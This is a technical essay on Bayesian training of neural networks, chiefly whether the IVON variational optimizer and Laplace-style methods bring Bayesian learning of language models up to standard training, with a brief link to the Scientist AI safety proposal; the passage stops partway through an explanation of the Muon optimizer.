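# Variational learning and Laplace fine-tuning of large language models as evidence that Bayesian training is catching up

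## What Bayesian training of a neural network is, and why Scientist AI raises the question

A neural network is a function whose output depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Standard training searches for one setting of the weights, known as a point estimate, that keeps the network's errors on a set of examples small. Bayesian training aims to find a probability distribution over all possible settings, with more probability on those that explain the examples better, and predicts by averaging over them. Researchers have worked on Bayesian training since the early 1990s, but for most of that time their methods produced smaller and less accurate networks than standard training did.

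Between 2023 and 2025, the gap between Bayesian and standard training seemed to narrow for language models. The optimizer IVON matched the usual optimizer on networks the size of GPT-2, and a method called Laplace-LoRA added Bayesian uncertainty to larger models after fine-tuning. This matters outside statistics because Scientist AI, a proposal for a safer kind of AI system, relies on Bayesian prediction.

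### One setting of the weights, or many

Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each setting once the data are in:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The prior $p(w)$ is the plausibility of a setting before any data, usually a broad bell curve around zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the answers in the training data. The evidence $p(D)$ is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. What comes out, $p(w \mid D)$, is the weight posterior. To predict an answer $y$ for a new input $x$, a Bayesian takes the prediction of every setting and weights it by the posterior:

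$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

This is the Bayesian model average.

A toy network with two weights shows the difference. It gives the probability that a mushroom is poisonous as $\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - 2)$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the cap is red and 0 if not, $x_2$ is 1 if it has spots and 0 if not, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The training data contain a red spotted mushroom, which is poisonous, and a plain one, which is edible. For simplicity, the weights $(w_1, w_2)$ have only two possible settings. Setting A = (4, 0) uses only the colour, and B = (0, 4) uses only the spots. Both settings give each right answer a probability of 0.88, so each setting has a likelihood of 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.78. If each has a prior of one half, each also has a posterior of one half.

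The next mushroom is red and has no spots. The probability that it is poisonous is 0.88 under A and 0.12 under B. A standard training run ends on A or B depending on its random starting point, and its output doesn't show that the data supported the opposite answer equally well. The Bayesian model average is 0.5. If the mushroom proves poisonous, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to 0.88, and the probability of poison for another red, spotless mushroom becomes 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.79.

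Wilson (2019) argues in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that the data often leave the weights of large networks underdetermined too. Wide valleys of nearly equal training loss contain networks that make meaningfully different predictions on new inputs. Adding a prior does not solve this by itself. Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, already amounts to finding the peak of the posterior, but it still predicts with only the weights at that peak. Wilson also notes that averaging over the posterior gains nothing when the data determine the weights tightly, because the posterior is then so narrow that the average agrees with the point estimate.

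### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

For the mushrooms, the sum for $p(D)$ had two terms. For a network with only 100 weights, each allowed ten values, it has $10^{100}$, one for each setting of the weights, and modern networks have millions or billions of weights. No formula shortens the sum, because the likelihood depends on the network's output and has too complicated a form (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*). Even a crude summary of the distribution over weights is too big to store. A Gaussian (bell curve) that records how every pair of weights varies together needs about $5 \times 10^{17}$ numbers for a billion weights.

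Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, measured how much computation a near-exact posterior takes on a small problem. They trained a 20-layer image classifier on about 41,000 pictures with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges on the true posterior if it runs long enough. Each of 870 iterations needed about 70,000 passes over the full dataset. The total equalled more than 60 million epochs, or passes, of ordinary training and ran on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The sampled networks' averaged predictions beat both a single network and a group of 50 networks in accuracy and in the quality of their probabilities. On artificially corrupted pictures, though, they did worse than methods that need less computation, and at high levels of corruption worse than one ordinary network. So even when the exact posterior can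 be computed, it is not necessarily the safer predictor on unfamiliar inputs.

Everyone else approximates, in one of three ways.

Variational learning picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and adjusts $q$ directly to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}[\bar\ell(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here $\bar\ell(w)$ is the average training loss, $\lambda$ is usually the number of training examples, and the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior $p$. Each step draws weights from $q$, computes their loss and uses it to update $q$. The first term favours a narrow distribution around a good setting, while the second stops the distribution from collapsing, because for a Gaussian the penalty grows without limit as the spread goes to zero. The common choice for $q$ is a "mean-field" Gaussian, which has a mean and a spread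 for each weight but does not model how weights vary together. This doubles the number of values to learn, which is still manageable.

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It centers a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its spread from the curvature of the loss there, with the prior's penalty included in the loss. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. The spread is wider when the loss is flatter because the data constrain the weight less.

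Sampling methods don't assume that the posterior has a particular shape. They move through the space of weights so that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The final prediction is a simple average of the network's predictions at the sampled weights.

The first two normally describe a single peak, while the posterior of a neural network has a complicated shape with many peaks. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) uses the near-exact runs of Izmailov and colleagues as its reference and concludes that approximations that need less compute often differ from it substantially. A method can therefore be useful and be called Bayesian without closely approximating the posterior defined by Bayes' rule.

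### Measuring whether the probabilities are any good

Accuracy counts right answers and ignores confidence. Calibration is the agreement between the two: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularized the usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

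$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Say a network makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right (0.80), and 40 at confidence 0.6 and gets 22 right (0.55). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Lower is better, but a forecaster who knows nothing can score zero by answering "50%" to every question in a balanced yes-or-no test.

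Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is harder to game, because its expected value is lowest only when the network's probabilities match the true ones. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the right answer. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 give losses of 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61, which average 1.80, so one confident mistake accounts for most of the score. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is $e$ raised to the average NLL per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). If a model gives the two right tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its NLL is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

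These scores can move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. During one stretch of training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities became less reliable and its NLL got worse.

### The cheap rivals

The same paper proposed a simple remedy, temperature scaling, that has compared well with more elaborate methods ever since. It divides all of a network's logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, by one number $T$ tuned on held-out data. With two classes and a logit gap of 4, the top class has probability 0.98; dividing by $T = 2$ lowers it to 0.88. The order of the classes doesn't change, so neither does accuracy. On that 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut ECE from 12.67% to 0.96%, and finding $T$ takes a fraction of a second. The method has become standard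 enough that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports models both with and without it, since differences in overall confidence can hide other trends.

Under setting A, the red spotted mushroom from the training data and the new red spotless one have the same logit, 2, so temperature scaling leaves the network equally confident about both, whatever $T$ is. The Bayesian average gives them different probabilities, 0.88 and 0.5. A Bayesian method has to demonstrate this kind of gain, and a drop in ECE relative to an untreated network does not show it.

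Deep ensembles are a stronger alternative. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposes training the same network several times from different random starts and averaging the predictions. If each run on the mushrooms is equally likely to end on A or B, five runs will all agree only one time in sixteen, and the rest of the time their disagreement will show up as uncertainty in the average. This requires training and running five networks. The 2016 paper presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods, whereas Wilson counts them as a rough Bayesian model average. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for sampling, call them a strong baseline but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. This dispute over the label matters less than a measurement by Izmailov and colleagues, who found that the predictions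 of deep ensembles were closer to the near-exact posterior's than those of standard variational inference were.

Monte Carlo dropout is the least compute-intensive way to get several predictions. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version, described in *Scaling Up Bayesian Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2023), leaves dropout on at prediction time and runs the network repeatedly, using the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. It approximates the posterior poorly. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) points out that it puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings (four for two weights) and that a dropout rate chosen by hand controls the result.

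### The doubts before 2023

Variational learning, the most direct of the three approaches, had the worst reputation. Drawing random weights at every step made the gradients noisy, and one of the few variational optimizers to give promising results on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, took about twice as much computation as standard training. Theoretical work then suggested deeper problems. Foong and Burt (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and the common ReLU activation. They proved that neither mean-field Gaussians nor Monte Carlo dropout can make such a network much less certain between two clusters of data than within them, even though a cautious predictor should be less certain in the gap. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved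 that in the networks they studied, the best mean-field distribution stays within a fixed divergence of the prior however wide the network is. The change in output that this divergence allows shrinks with the square root of the width, so a wide enough network predicts as if it had seen no data. Many researchers concluded that Bayesian learning forces a choice between accuracy and good uncertainty estimates.

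The proofs were too narrow to support the pessimistic conclusion. Coker and colleagues' proof requires activation functions symmetric about zero, such as tanh, and they give a counterexample with ReLU and call their bounds too loose for networks of ordinary width. For deeper networks, Foong and Burt proved that good mean-field approximations exist, although training often failed to find them in their experiments. The practical record was a better argument for pessimism. Shen, Daheim and colleagues, who introduced IVON in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), could still write that no earlier variational method had accurately trained a large language model from scratch with about as much computation as Adam, the standard optimizer.

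### Scientist AI and the inference under test

Scientist AI is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and collaborators for a system that predicts and explains but pursues no goals. In the first description, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), it would generate theories about the world, weight them by a Bayesian posterior, and answer questions by averaging over them. It could serve as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems. The safety argument follows the mushroom argument. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, the system should report a substantial probability of harm, whereas ordinary training might settle on the reassuring explanation by accident. The posterior in the 2025 paper is over theories, and the one in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested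 AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is over the truth of statements in natural language. Both differ from a posterior over a network's weights.

According to the 2025 paper, its inference methods had so far handled only short theories in narrow domains and had not yet been shown to scale. News of Bayesian methods working on language models therefore looks relevant. If Bayesian training is catching up with standard training, and Scientist AI needs Bayesian prediction at scale, then Scientist AI may arrive sooner. This argument could fail if Bayesian training is catching up less than it seems, or if progress on Bayesian inference over a network's weights does little to improve Bayesian prediction about statements.

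Testing the first step takes a definition. Bayesian training has caught up when it reaches the accuracy, scale and cost of standard training and adds something that standard training lacks, which makes four things to measure:

- Accuracy: test accuracy or perplexity against a well-tuned standard optimizer, on the same network and data.
- Scale: the number of weights that actually carry a distribution. A fine-tuning method may freeze billions of weights and treat only a few million as uncertain.
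- Cost: training time and memory, plus the price of prediction, since averaging over ten settings means running the network ten times.
- Added value: better NLL, better calibration or better recognition of unfamiliar inputs than temperature scaling, a deep ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout can supply for the same money.

A result can do well on some of these and fail the rest. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run had higher accuracy than standard training and lower NLL than a 50-network ensemble, but it used a small network and took 60 million epochs.

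## IVON: training GPT-2 from scratch with a variational optimizer

IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) is an optimizer, the part of a training program that changes the weights after each batch of data. It minimizes the variational objective directly, so a finished run returns a mean and a spread for every weight. Shen and colleagues used it to train three GPT-2 networks from scratch, the largest with 773 million weights. These reached slightly lower perplexity than networks they trained with AdamW, the version of Adam that most language model developers use by default. This is a strong result on the scale criterion, because every weight had a distribution from the first step. The method's accuracy, computing requirements and added value still need a closer look, as does the algorithm itself.

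### The best spread for one weight

The variational objective, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}[\bar\ell(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is easiest to solve for a single weight. Let $q$ be a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the prior be a Gaussian around zero with variance $1/s_0$. Suppose that the average loss near $m$ is a parabola with curvature $c$. Spreading the weight over a width $\sigma$ then raises the expected loss by $\tfrac12 c\sigma^2$. The part of the objective that depends on $\sigma$ is

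$$\tfrac12\lambda c\,\sigma^2 + \tfrac12 s_0\sigma^2 - \ln\sigma$$

where the last two terms come from the KL divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda c + s_0} = \frac{1}{\lambda(c+\delta)}, \qquad \delta = \frac{s_0}{\lambda}$$

With a curvature $c$ of 0.01, a $\lambda$ of 10,000 and a negligible prior, the best $\sigma$ is 0.1. If the weight has no effect on the loss, $c$ is zero and the best $\sigma$ equals the spread of the prior. An optimizer for this objective must therefore estimate the curvature for every weight with little computation.

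### One step of the algorithm

IVON keeps three running quantities for each weight: the mean $m$, an average gradient $g$ and an average curvature $h$. AdamW also keeps three, but uses an average squared gradient instead of $h$.

1. Draw $\theta$ from the Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and compute the batch's gradient $\hat g$ at $\theta$. AdamW computes the gradient at its current weights, with no draw.
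2. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$. AdamW computes $\hat g^2$ here.
3. Update the average gradient, $g \leftarrow \beta_1 g + (1-\beta_1)\hat g$. AdamW does the same.
4. Update the average curvature and keep it positive:
$$h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\hat h + \tfrac12(1-\beta_2)^2\frac{(h-\hat h)^2}{h+\delta}$$
AdamW's version has only the first two terms, since a squared gradient is never negative.
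5. Move the mean, $m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,(\bar g + \delta m)/(h+\delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\bar g$ is $g$ corrected for having started at zero. AdamW divides by the square root of its average instead, and applies weight decay separately.
6. Set $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}$, the formula derived above. AdamW has no such step.

The prior enters through $\delta$, which pulls the mean toward zero in step 5 and stops the spread from growing without limit in step 6. Switching from Adam adds two lines to the training loop. One draw per step is usually enough.

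Osawa and colleagues published IVON's predecessor, VOGN (Variational Online Gauss-Newton), in 2019. It gave promising results on ImageNet with about twice the usual computation. Like IVON, VOGN draws weights and moves the mean by gradient over curvature, but in step 2 it squares each training example's gradient separately and then averages the squares. Deep-learning software normally returns only the average gradient of a batch, so computing the separate squares takes extra time and memory. On ResNet-20, a small image network with 20 layers, VOGN took 0.68 hours, while IVON and AdamW each took 0.38.

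Squaring the batch's average gradient, as Adam does, takes less computation than squaring each example's gradient separately, but it loses information. For instance, gradients of +1 and −1 average to zero, so the squared average is zero, even though each squared gradient is one. Shen and colleagues tried all three estimates in otherwise similar training on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Accuracy was 88.8% with the squared batch gradient, 92.4% with VOGN's estimate and 92.6% with IVON's. VOGN also keeps training stable by adding a damping constant to the curvature, which IVON does not use. The constant narrows every $\sigma$ for reasons unrelated to the prior or the data.

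### One weight by hand

A single gradient contains no second derivative, so IVON estimates curvature by also using the random draw of the weight. It multiplies the gradient at the draw by the draw's offset from the mean, then divides by the variance $\sigma^2$. Take a weight with curvature 0.01 and $\sigma = 0.1$, whose mean $m$ is at the bottom of the parabola. A draw 0.05 above the mean has a gradient of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which gives an estimate of 0.0005 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 0.0025. A draw 0.15 above the mean has a gradient of 0.0015 and gives 0.0225. The first estimate is a quarter of the true curvature and the second is more than double. In general, a draw $\theta$ gives the estimate $0.01\,(\theta-m)^2/\sigma^2$, and these estimates average 0.01 because the average of $(\theta-m)^2$ over all draws is exactly $\sigma^2$.

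Now move the mean to 0.2 above the bottom. The slope at the mean is 0.002. A draw 0.05 above it has a gradient of 0.0025 and yields 0.0125, while a draw 0.05 below has a gradient of 0.0015 and yields −0.0075. The two average 0.0025, just as before, because the slope's contribution cancels between opposite draws. But a single estimate can be negative even though the curvature isn't, and a negative $h+\delta$ would send the mean uphill and leave $\sigma$ undefined. The last term in step 4 prevents this. Write $H$ for $h+\delta$ and $r$ for $(1-\beta_2)(\hat h-h)$, and the new value of $H$ works out to

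$$\frac{(H+r)^2 + H^2}{2H}$$

which is never less than half the old one, however bad the estimate.

In step 5, dividing the average gradient of 0.002 by the curvature of 0.01 gives 0.2, which is exactly the distance to the bottom. This is Newton's method, and with a learning rate of 1 it would reach the bottom in one step. Adam divides 0.002 by the square root of its square, which gives 1, so it moves by the learning rate regardless of the distance.

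The GPT-2 runs differed from this description in two ways. First, Shen and colleagues clipped the ratio in step 5 to at most 0.001 in either direction, because transformers (the network design behind GPT-2) can be unstable without clipping. The smallest network had a learning rate of 0.3, so none of its weights could move more than 0.0003 in a step. The curvature average started at 0.001, so at first the clip applied to any weight whose average gradient exceeded about one millionth. A clipped update keeps only the sign of the gradient, so it is no longer a Newton step.

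Second, the curvature average changes very slowly. IVON's $\beta_2$ was 0.99999, so its average covers roughly the last 100,000 batches, which was the length of the whole run. AdamW's was 0.95, which covers roughly the last 20. IVON doesn't correct $h$ for its starting value, which is picked by hand and still has a weight of $0.99999^{100{,}000} \approx 0.37$ at the end of a run.

The slow average affects how far the spreads can count as a posterior. In *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the smallest run with the same set-up and list its $\lambda$ as $10^{10}$, close to the number of tokens in the training text. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, a weight that has no effect on the loss should end with the prior's spread, $1/\sqrt{\lambda\delta} = 0.01$. Under IVON, its $h$ would have fallen only from 0.001 to about 0.00037 by the last step,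 giving a $\sigma$ of about 0.0005, some twenty times narrower than the objective's optimum. These figures are calculated from the published settings, and the spreads of weights that do affect the loss also depend on their curvature estimates. But they suggest that the Gaussian around the trained GPT-2 weights partly reflects the starting value chosen for $h$.

The starting value also has to be chosen carefully. On ResNet-20, the same starting value of 0.001 left accuracy at 9.9%, no better than guessing among ten classes, while 0.01 gave 86.7% and 0.5 gave 92.7%. Shen and colleagues say good results with IVON are often very easy to obtain, but a later application, *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026), notes that some settings require careful configuration.

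### The three GPT-2 runs

Each run processed 49.2 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, over 100,000 steps of 480 text passages each. *FOGO* (2026), a paper on a different optimizer, reports that the collection holds about 9 billion tokens, so each network saw most of the text five times or more. Training took up to three days on eight A100 graphics processors. The table gives perplexity on held-out text. The last column gives the difference in NLL per token, in nats (natural-log units), which is the logarithm of the perplexity ratio: $\ln(18.1/17.9) \approx 0.011$.

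| Weights | AdamW | IVON | Gain in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 |

On the largest network, a gain of 0.031 nats means that IVON's model gave the right token about 3% more probability, as a geometric average. On the smallest, the increase was about 1%. Because both perplexities for the smallest network are rounded to one decimal, the true gap between them could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the GPT-2 scores have no error bars. Bayesian methods used to lose accuracy at this scale, so even a tie would be progress, and the runs support at least a tie.

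The gain seems to grow with model size, which would matter if the trend continued. But there are only three sizes, and differences in learning rate make the trend harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues lowered IVON's learning rate from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.15 as the networks grew, but they list a single value for AdamW, 0.0006. If they used 0.0006 for all three networks, the gain could have grown partly because that rate suited the larger ones less well.

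IVON also took longer than AdamW to train GPT-2, although Shen and colleagues describe its computational requirements as nearly identical to Adam's, as they were for ResNet-20. They measured 18.5 hours against 15.0 at 125 million weights (23% more) and 44.7 against 37.5 at 355 million (19% more), with 6% and 17% more memory. They suspect the extra sampling step and unoptimized code. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) makes that plausible, since it measured training times only 0.8% to 4.2% longer than AdamW's on models that combine images and text, although the overhead in both time and memory rose with model size. The GPT-2 comparison gave both optimizers the same number of tokens, but in 18.5 hours AdamW could have processed about 61 billion instead of 49 billion, which might have erased IVON's lead of 0.011 nats.

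### What averaging adds

The perplexities in the table were measured with the mean weights, which run as one ordinary network. Averaging predictions over weights drawn from the fitted Gaussian lowered GPT-2's perplexity further, but only with more than about 8 draws, and therefore more than about eight times the computation. This is probably because the mean is near a minimum of the loss and each draw has a higher loss, so averaging needs many draws to make up for their individual errors.

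Image classification shows the division of labour more clearly, because Shen and colleagues reported the mean and the 64-draw average separately. They trained ResNet-50, with 26 million weights, on ImageNet for 200 epochs:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD with momentum | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
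| IVON, 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

The abstract's claim of around 2% better accuracy compares IVON with AdamW. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) was the stronger baseline here, and IVON beats it by 0.8 points. Using the mean weights alone gives most of that lead. Averaging predictions over sampled weights adds little accuracy but improves calibration considerably.

That improvement could be the added value that a Bayesian method has to show, but Shen and colleagues left temperature scaling, the competitor that takes the least compute, out of their main uncertainty test. In that test, on CIFAR-10, they compared IVON with AdamW and seven other methods. IVON had an ECE of 0.008, the same as Monte Carlo dropout, and a better NLL (0.219 against 0.242). A deep ensemble of five networks had a better NLL than one IVON run, at 0.198, and five IVON runs together did better still, at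 0.179. On deliberately corrupted pictures, IVON did best when the corruption was mild, but when it was severe, IVON did clearly worse than SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training.

The evidence that IVON can approximate a real posterior comes from a competition at NeurIPS 2021. The organizers scored entries by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of TPUs, and an earlier version of IVON won both tracks. Because the winning entry combined several independently trained IVON runs, it is weak evidence of how well a single Gaussian approximates the posterior, especially one fitted to GPT-2.

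IVON's curvature estimates are also useful without averaging. Developers sometimes merge several fine-tuned copies of a model into one, favoring, for each parameter, the copy whose loss is most sensitive to it. Measuring that sensitivity usually takes another pass through the data after training, but IVON already produces an estimate, $h$, during training. Using $h$, Shen and colleagues merged five text classifiers into a model with an average accuracy of 94.0%, compared with 93.9% using the extra pass. They also used the spreads to predict ImageNet test loss from training data alone. The prediction followed the real curve closely, while one based on AdamW's statistics did not, though they chose IVON's starting curvature for that experiment partly because it made the prediction faithful. These uses are convenient, but less important than trustworthy uncertainty would be.

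### How strong was the baseline?

Shen and colleagues report "overwhelming evidence" for variational learning. The weakest part of their case is AdamW's tuning. For GPT-2, they took AdamW's settings from earlier work and found IVON's by a grid search on a smaller model. A search is reasonable for a new optimizer with unfamiliar settings, and searching on the full-sized networks might have improved IVON further. But the comparison was very close, and only IVON's settings were chosen for this experiment. That could have affected the result, since *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that a better learning rate alone could make a common AdamW recipe up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million weights.

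One of the paper's other experiments shows how this can happen. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, a language model with 440 million weights, on eight standard language tasks. IVON beat their own AdamW runs on six tasks, tied on one and lost on one. They also reported the AdamW scores that DeBERTaV3's developers had published. IVON matched those on two tasks and fell short on the other six, by up to a point. Which optimizer won therefore depended on which AdamW scores were used for the comparison. Shen and colleagues could not reproduce the published scores, and they say they lacked the computing power to try every setting the developers had listed. The published scores may also have benefited from luck or from unpublished details.

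The ImageNet result has a similar weakness. Shen and colleagues note that they ran AdamW with the default value for one constant and that larger values could bring it closer to SGD. In a separate 100-epoch experiment, IVON reached 75% accuracy and AdamW 74.7%, so most of IVON's two-point lead depends on the longer schedule or other differences in settings.

### Noise and flatter solutions

If the mean weights are better than AdamW's, the reason need not be Bayesian inference. For the image results, Shen and colleagues suggest that the random draws steer training toward flat minima, where the loss changes little when the weights move. Networks at flat minima often do better on new data. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025) worked out how this steering happens in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*.

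The analysis starts with ordinary gradient descent on a parabola with curvature $c$. At a distance $d$ from the bottom, the gradient is $cd$, so a step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the distance to $(1-\alpha c)\,d$. The distance shrinks only if $c < 2/\alpha$. With a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle in a valley with a curvature below 20 but bounces out of a sharper one. In real networks trained this way, the sharpness (the largest curvature in any direction) tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\alpha$ and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability.

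Now add noise to the weight before taking each gradient, and average over $N$ draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared distance after a step is

$$(1-\alpha c)^2 d^2 + \alpha^2c^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

and it is smaller than $d^2$ only if

$$c < \frac{2}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{d^2}{d^2+\sigma^2/N}$$

The last factor is always below one, so noise lowers the limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and both $d$ and $\sigma$ at 0.1, the limit falls from 20 to 10 with one draw per step, and to 16 with four. The noisy version leaves valleys with curvatures between its limit and 20, where ordinary gradient descent would stay. Ghosh and colleagues prove an equivalent condition for parabolas in many dimensions.

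They then tested the prediction on three kinds of image network trained on CIFAR-10. In all three, training with weight noise reached flatter regions and higher test accuracy than gradient descent. More noise and fewer draws gave flatter solutions, up to the point where training broke down, and in a small network the sharpness stayed close to the predicted limit throughout. They could not derive the limit for IVON, whose noise changes during training. However, they measured a version of sharpness adjusted for each optimizer's step sizes and found that it was lower under IVON than under Adam.

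In most of these experiments, the researchers set a fixed noise size by hand instead of inferring how uncertain each weight should be, and the benefit still appeared. Noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian did even better. Since noise with arbitrary spreads can also produce good mean weights, good mean weights are poor evidence that IVON's spreads describe real uncertainty.

It is less clear whether flatness explains the GPT-2 gain. Ghosh and colleagues, four of whom also worked on IVON, did not test language models. Flatness is meant to explain why one network does better on new data than another that fits its training data equally well. But on GPT-2, IVON's training loss was as low as AdamW's or lower, which suggests more effective optimization. Two other studies fit that reading. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) continued the pretraining of two small language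 models and found that perplexity depended mainly on the underlying optimizer, while seeking flat regions helped later, when the models were fine-tuned or compressed. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) reached flat regions without a distribution over weights, for instance with larger learning rates. Their models had 20 to 150 million weights and forgot up to 80% less of their earlier training when fine-tuned.

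For GPT-2, the gain therefore more likely comes from IVON's curvature-based steps and its tuning. Running AdamW with weight noise of the same size and equally thorough tuning would help separate the explanations. If flatness explains the gain, models pretrained with IVON should also forget less during fine-tuning than models pretrained with AdamW.

### Repeats and larger runs

The closest thing to a replication is by Daheim and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original. They trained the 125-million-weight GPT-2 again and got a perplexity of 18.0 with IVON and 18.4 with AdamW, a difference of 0.022 nats. The perplexity gap was twice the original 0.2. But AdamW's perplexity had risen from 18.1 to 18.4 between the two papers on what should have been the same recipe, a shift larger than the original gap. At this size, IVON's lead is about as large as the variation between experiments.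 IVON was ahead both times, which is mild evidence that the lead is real.

The same paper contains less favourable results. On ImageNet with 90 epochs of training instead of 200, IVON, AdamW and SGD all finished at about the same accuracy. When Daheim and colleagues continued training an IVON-trained GPT-2 on new text, they found IVON less stable at higher learning rates and lowered its rate from 0.3 to 0.04.

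Their own proposal was a correction that uses occasional large batches to make IVON's gradients less noisy. It reduced the perplexity from 18.0 to 17.4, but it needed so many additional gradient computations that simply tripling the batch size worked about as well. Either way, the extra computation brought a larger gain than the switch from AdamW to IVON had.

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the GPT-2 runs, and no language model above 773 million weights seems to have been pretrained with a variational method. *FOGO* trained a GPT-2 of the same size on the same text for the same 49.2 billion tokens, but compared its new optimizer with Adam and the newer Muon, not with IVON. Other groups have mostly used IVON to fine-tune existing models. Work on other variational methods has also avoided training from scratch. *Large-scale Score-based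 Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) fitted a Gaussian to an image network of 305 million weights, starting from publicly available trained weights because training such a network from scratch is very difficult.

The *Team Approx Bayes* page on Hugging Face, where the IVON researchers share their models, has the 125- and 355-million-weight networks, both last updated in January 2024. Outsiders can use them to check whether these two networks forget less during fine-tuning. The 773-million-weight network, which had the largest gain, is not on the page.

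## Muon and the moving baseline for pretraining

IVON's main achievement was to match AdamW, but AdamW is no longer the only serious choice for training a large language model. The optimizer Muon appeared in December 2024, and within a year *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (2025) described it as becoming, and perhaps already being, the industry's go-to optimizer. DeepSeek has since used it to train a model with 1.6 trillion weights. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), by the NVIDIA researchers Khona, Vavre and colleagues, reports that Adam-style optimizers were still the most common in mid-2026. Even so, a Bayesian method that matches AdamW may now trail the best standard training, by an amount that depends on how much better Muon is.

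### How Muon works

AdamW scales the step for each weight separately. Muon instead updates each weight matrix as a whole, and these matrices contain most of a transformer's weights.

1. Accumulate momentum: $M \leftarrow \beta M + (1-\beta)G$, where $G$ is the batch's gradient for that matrix. AdamW keeps the same running average.
2. Orthogonalize the momentum. Any matrix can be factored as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of $M$ along each of them (the singular values). Muon sets all the strengths to about one, which leaves $UV^\top$.
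3. Apply the result: subtract $UV^\top$, times a learning rate and a scaling factor, from the weights. Weight decay also shrinks them slightly.

Suppose that the momentum for a tiny matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

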